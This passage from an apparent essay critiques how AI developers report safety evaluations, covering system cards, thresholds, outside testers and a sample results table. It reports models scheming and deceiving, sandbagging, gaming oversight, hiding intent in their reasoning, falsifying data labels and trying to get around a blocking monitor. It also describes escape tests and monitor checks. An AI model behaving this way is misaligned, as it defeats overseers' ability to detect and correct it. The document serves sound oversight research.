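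McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT, the checklist for clinical trial reports, as a precedent for STREAM. Like CONSORT, STREAM assesses how well a study is reported, not how good the study is, so a developer could get a full score for clearly describing a useless test. McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody should use STREAM to decide whether a model is safe.

However, STREAM omits an important part of CONSORT. None of its 28 criteria covers planned tests that the developer never ran, the scores of earlier checkpoints, or whether anything was halted. A developer could describe six tests perfectly and leave out a seventh that the model failed. STREAM does cover whether the developer registered in advance what would disprove its conclusions, which would make such an omission harder. It also gives credit only for information in the report itself, not in other documents the report refers to.

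### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Even a clear report may describe tests that nobody else can rerun. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential claims are often the hardest to check. They list five kinds of claim and the evidence typically missing for each.

| Example of a claim | What a reader would need | What is typically missing |
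|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, the grading rules and the model version | The prompts, instructions to graders, and the reason for the threshold |
| Training cut toxic outputs by 80% | The original model, the training settings, and the reward model that scored outputs | The reward model and the software for the tests |
| Outside testers found no help with weapons above the threshold | The testers' procedure, and the threshold with its justification | Both |
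| The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the grading rules and the checkpoint | The jailbreaks and the grading rules |
| The model poses little risk to critical infrastructure | The scope, the method and the testers' qualifications | A clear method and any independent access |

The researchers want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require a "claim inventory" from authors who make safety claims about frontier models. For each claim, they would list the evidence needed to evaluate it and choose one of three levels of disclosure. At the first level, anyone can rerun the test. At the second, a confidential panel or approved auditors see the sensitive material, and the public gets a summary. At the third, nobody outside can see the evidence, and the authors may not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

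In the running example, the developer keeps its 100 intrusion tasks secret. If it lets an outside evaluator rerun them, it can still claim, with some qualification, that the model is below its limit. Otherwise, it can describe the test but should drop the claim. This rule is attractive because it lets a developer keep its tasks secret but limits what it can gain from the secrecy.

Conferences can reject papers, but they have no control over system cards, where companies make most of these claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues still expect some influence, because system cards cite NeurIPS research. Regulators could have more influence by applying the same three levels to the reports that the law already requires. The list of gaps also rests on the researchers' own judgement of what is typical, and they do not count how often each gap occurs.

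### Earlier checkpoints

A report that covers only the finished model can omit a problem that the developer found and fixed, or one that later training merely taught the model to hide. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 also covered an early version of the model. Apollo Research had found that this version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic believed it had since largely fixed the underlying problem. Because the card included Apollo's findings, readers could at least ask whether the fix had worked.

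Anthropic has continued to report on some unfinished versions of its models. It checked two partly trained snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 and the final model for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), as thezvi noted in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

In the Astra card, OpenAI reports how several kinds of behaviour changed over training, including how often Astra engaged in "oversight gaming", in which a model undermines a test by acting on its beliefs about how people are grading or watching it. OpenAI also discloses that Astra became better at controlling its written reasoning during reinforcement learning. This is a safety concern because monitors rely on that reasoning to detect misbehaviour. A single score for the finished model would not have shown that the problem grew during training.

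OpenAI gives less detail about halts. In the card's section on internal use, it mentions the paused Astra workloads and new alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, but not the dates of the pauses or the scores needed to pass.

The main conclusions of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, compare the model with earlier products. For example, Anthropic judged the model's ability to do AI research equal to or slightly above that of Claude Mythos 5.1. Comparisons like this show progress since the last release, but they don't show how the model changed during training.

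Readers can spot a missing evaluation history by checking whether each result comes with a model version and a date. For instance, OpenAI describes the version of Astra that Apollo tested as "near-final", so readers may ask what changed afterwards.

### Reworded thresholds

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, partly because the model's weaknesses limited its ability to "substitute for scarce human expertise". Anthropic had adopted that wording only a few months earlier. Its previous test was whether a model could "significantly help" people who wanted to make such weapons, as thezvi pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.8*.

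The new threshold is harder to reach. A model that can replace a leading specialist would also be a significant help, but a model might greatly help a skilled team without being able to replace anyone. thezvi also noted that in its policy Anthropic called the change a revision, but in the Opus 4.8 system card it called the change a clarification.

Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, if it believes that a shortage of experts is the main obstacle to such attacks. It also disclosed the change in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which has a section on policy changes that covers this threshold and another for the automation of AI research. But readers have to compare several documents to see how the new wording affects the verdict on a particular model. A developer could spare them this by printing the old and new wording in the system card and judging the model by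 each.

Adding a single word can narrow a promise. On 10 February, Anthropic changed a commitment in the Opus 4.6 card from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". It listed both versions and explained that the new one matched its original commitment in the Opus 4.5 card, so anyone can check the change.

Companies often provide less than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. If a company doesn't keep a list of changes with reasons, outsiders have trouble telling whether a change is a sensible update or a retreat from its commitments.

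### Retired tests

Developers stop using a test when it becomes saturated, meaning that recent models score close to the maximum. How much this matters depends on what the test measures. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of a model. Recent models almost always resisted the attacks, so readers lost little information, although a later model could do worse without anyone noticing.

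A model that gets top marks on a dangerous capability test can do everything the testers were worried about, so the test can no longer rule out danger. If the developer retires the test and relies on general impressions, the evidence becomes weaker just as the model becomes more capable. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that Anthropic's tests of whether a model could work autonomously were fully saturated and that the company was going on "vibes".

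Anthropic gave two reasons for concluding that Opus 5.5 had not crossed its threshold for AI research: the model was still far from replacing the company's research staff, and internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. The second reason rests on measurements, but outsiders can't repeat them. A developer that retires a test should publish the last score, name the replacement, and state whether it chose the replacement before seeing how the model scored on it. Until the replacement is ready, the developer should treat a saturated test of a dangerous capability as if the model had crossed the threshold.

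### Conclusions without numbers

In its summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That statement could follow an hour of testing or a month, so to judge how reassuring it is, readers need to check how many attempts the testers made, how skilled they were and how much time they had.

A developer's statement that it "could not rule out" a dangerous ability is also hard to interpret. It could describe a model that narrowly missed a clear pass mark, or one for which the developer had no useful test. A developer that says this and adds safeguards is being cautious, but readers should still look for the score that would have ruled the ability out.

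Ratings such as "low" have the same weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and explained why. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting a change for the worse, but without a range of probabilities for each rating, readers can't tell how much the risk increased.

The Astra card reports raw counts, which let readers estimate the uncertainty in its results. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the next step in a simulation. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of 53%. From those counts, a reader can calculate that the true fall was probably between about 30% and 70%, if the flags were roughly independent. OpenAI also reported that Astra's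 reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. The fall was about the same when OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model showed this awareness.

### What outside testers checked

Anthropic's customer announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and Frontier Design as outside evaluators that tested the model before release. In the next sentence, Anthropic calls Opus 5.5 the best model so far on the company's own alignment test. A hurried reader might conclude that METR had checked the model's alignment.

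METR (2026) asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had 10 business days to test the model and used five tasks. It did not assess alignment or verify that the model was below any threshold in Anthropic's policies. In the system card, Anthropic calls the outside findings "consistent" with its own conclusion about AI research, which is a weaker claim than saying that METR confirmed that conclusion.

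METR also explained how the text in the card was written. METR worked unpaid. It wrote the first draft, which Anthropic could edit, and approved the final version. Every outside summary should include a note like this.

Apollo Research had three days to evaluate Astra, and had fast access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, however, Astra's reasoning included references to being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo therefore did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, and OpenAI included that judgement in the card.

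The card also includes a summary of the UK AI Security Institute's supply-chain tests, and the card's list of changes does not show that this summary was added later. Customers therefore appear to have had a warning at launch, before the institute published its own account.

### Late and missing reports

In 2025, several developers published their reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model.

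California's law has since required developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day they release it. Lateness should be easy to measure because the release date is public. Goldacre and his colleagues used the same kind of information to build their website of overdue trials. A similar list for AI would need only each model's release date and report date, plus the developer's reason for any model it considered exempt.

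AI developers averaged 40 points out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues. No major developer adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers could not tell how much of a high score came from memorised answers.

Reuel and colleagues compared cases in which a developer and an outsider had both published a result. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to reproduce their results, and the developers supplied none. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had published a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. Most of these tests measured general ability, not safety, but the results show how much a score can depend on who ran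 the test.

### Objections to fuller reports

#### Hazardous details and trade secrets

A report on a model's biological weapons evaluations could help someone build a weapon. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out hazardous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. This is a good solution as long as the statement makes clear what the body saw and concluded. Developers can also describe their own omissions. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic explains why it redacted passages and identifies who can read the full text.

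Trade secrets need less protection than developers sometimes suggest, since a report can give relative amounts of computing power instead of absolute ones.

#### Cost

Safety teams often write these reports under commercial deadlines. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria, and they provide a three-page template. Reporting dozens of tests is still a lot of work for a developer. STREAM reduces that work slightly by asking for less explanation of what a score means if the test is not central to the safety assessment.

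The work involved is a weak reason not to report the history, because most of the information already exists. A developer that kept a deviation log only has to publish it. Anthropic's August report covers a single type of risk in more than 60 pages, so adding a one-page table of planned tests and results would take little extra work.

#### The incentive to test less

Fuller reports could also discourage testing. Suppose staff think of a new test two weeks before launch. If they run it and the model fails, the company has to publish the failure and perhaps delay the release, so a cautious lawyer might recommend not running it.

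Listing every planned test stops a developer from quietly skipping one, but the list doesn't cover tests devised later, which can also be valuable. OpenAI created two of its alignment tests after Astra's training had ended, so Astra could not have learned to pass them. In one, a second AI model blocked a command from the model being tested and told it not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

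The rules for unplanned tests should therefore be looser. A developer could publish how many it ran, and give details only of those that crossed a threshold or influenced a decision. Some mildly bad results would be counted but not described, which seems acceptable if it encourages staff to look for problems. Legislators could help by copying the FDA's rule that a safety report is not an admission of causing harm. An outside evaluator working inside the company could also run tests that employees would prefer to avoid.

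### The finished results table

Suppose the developer in the running example met its conditions after the 31% score and resumed training. After one more doubling of compute, the model scored 37%. The developer halted training again and ended the run there. It could report the whole history on one page.

| Test | In the original plan? | Result (95% interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion tasks, first checkpoint | Yes | 20 of 100 (13–29%) | Below the 28% warning line; training continued |
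| Intrusion tasks, 4 times the compute | Yes | 31 of 100 (23–41%) | Above the line; training and staff use with tools halted within 24 hours |
| New tasks, same checkpoint | No | 24 of 100, or 55 of 200 in total (22–34%) | Too close to the line; halt continued |
| Monitor, 59 planted break-ins | Yes | Caught all 59 (at least 95%, with 95% confidence) | First condition for resuming met |
| Two-week escape test by outsiders | Yes | No escape | Second condition met; reviewer set the next test; training resumed |
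| Intrusion tasks, 8 times the compute | No | 37 of 100 (28–47%) | Above the line; training halted, then ended |
| Intrusion tasks, 16 times the compute | Yes | Not run | Training had already ended |
| Final model without safeguards, outside evaluator's tools | Yes | 44 of 100 (35–54%) | Could be above the 50% limit; advanced cyber use for approved customers only |
| Final model with public safeguards | Yes | 2 of 100 (1–7%) | General release approved |

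Below the table, the developer would list the tools and computing time it used, link to its deviation log, and say that it had withheld the tasks, the successful attack methods and the absolute amounts of compute. The outside evaluator would confirm that it had seen all three.

The outside evaluator's tools raised the score by 7 points, most of the 10 the developer had allowed for better elicitation, so anyone planning the next model would want a larger allowance. Publishing only the last row would have been truthful, but readers would not have learned that training had halted twice or that the model might complete half the tasks without its safeguards.
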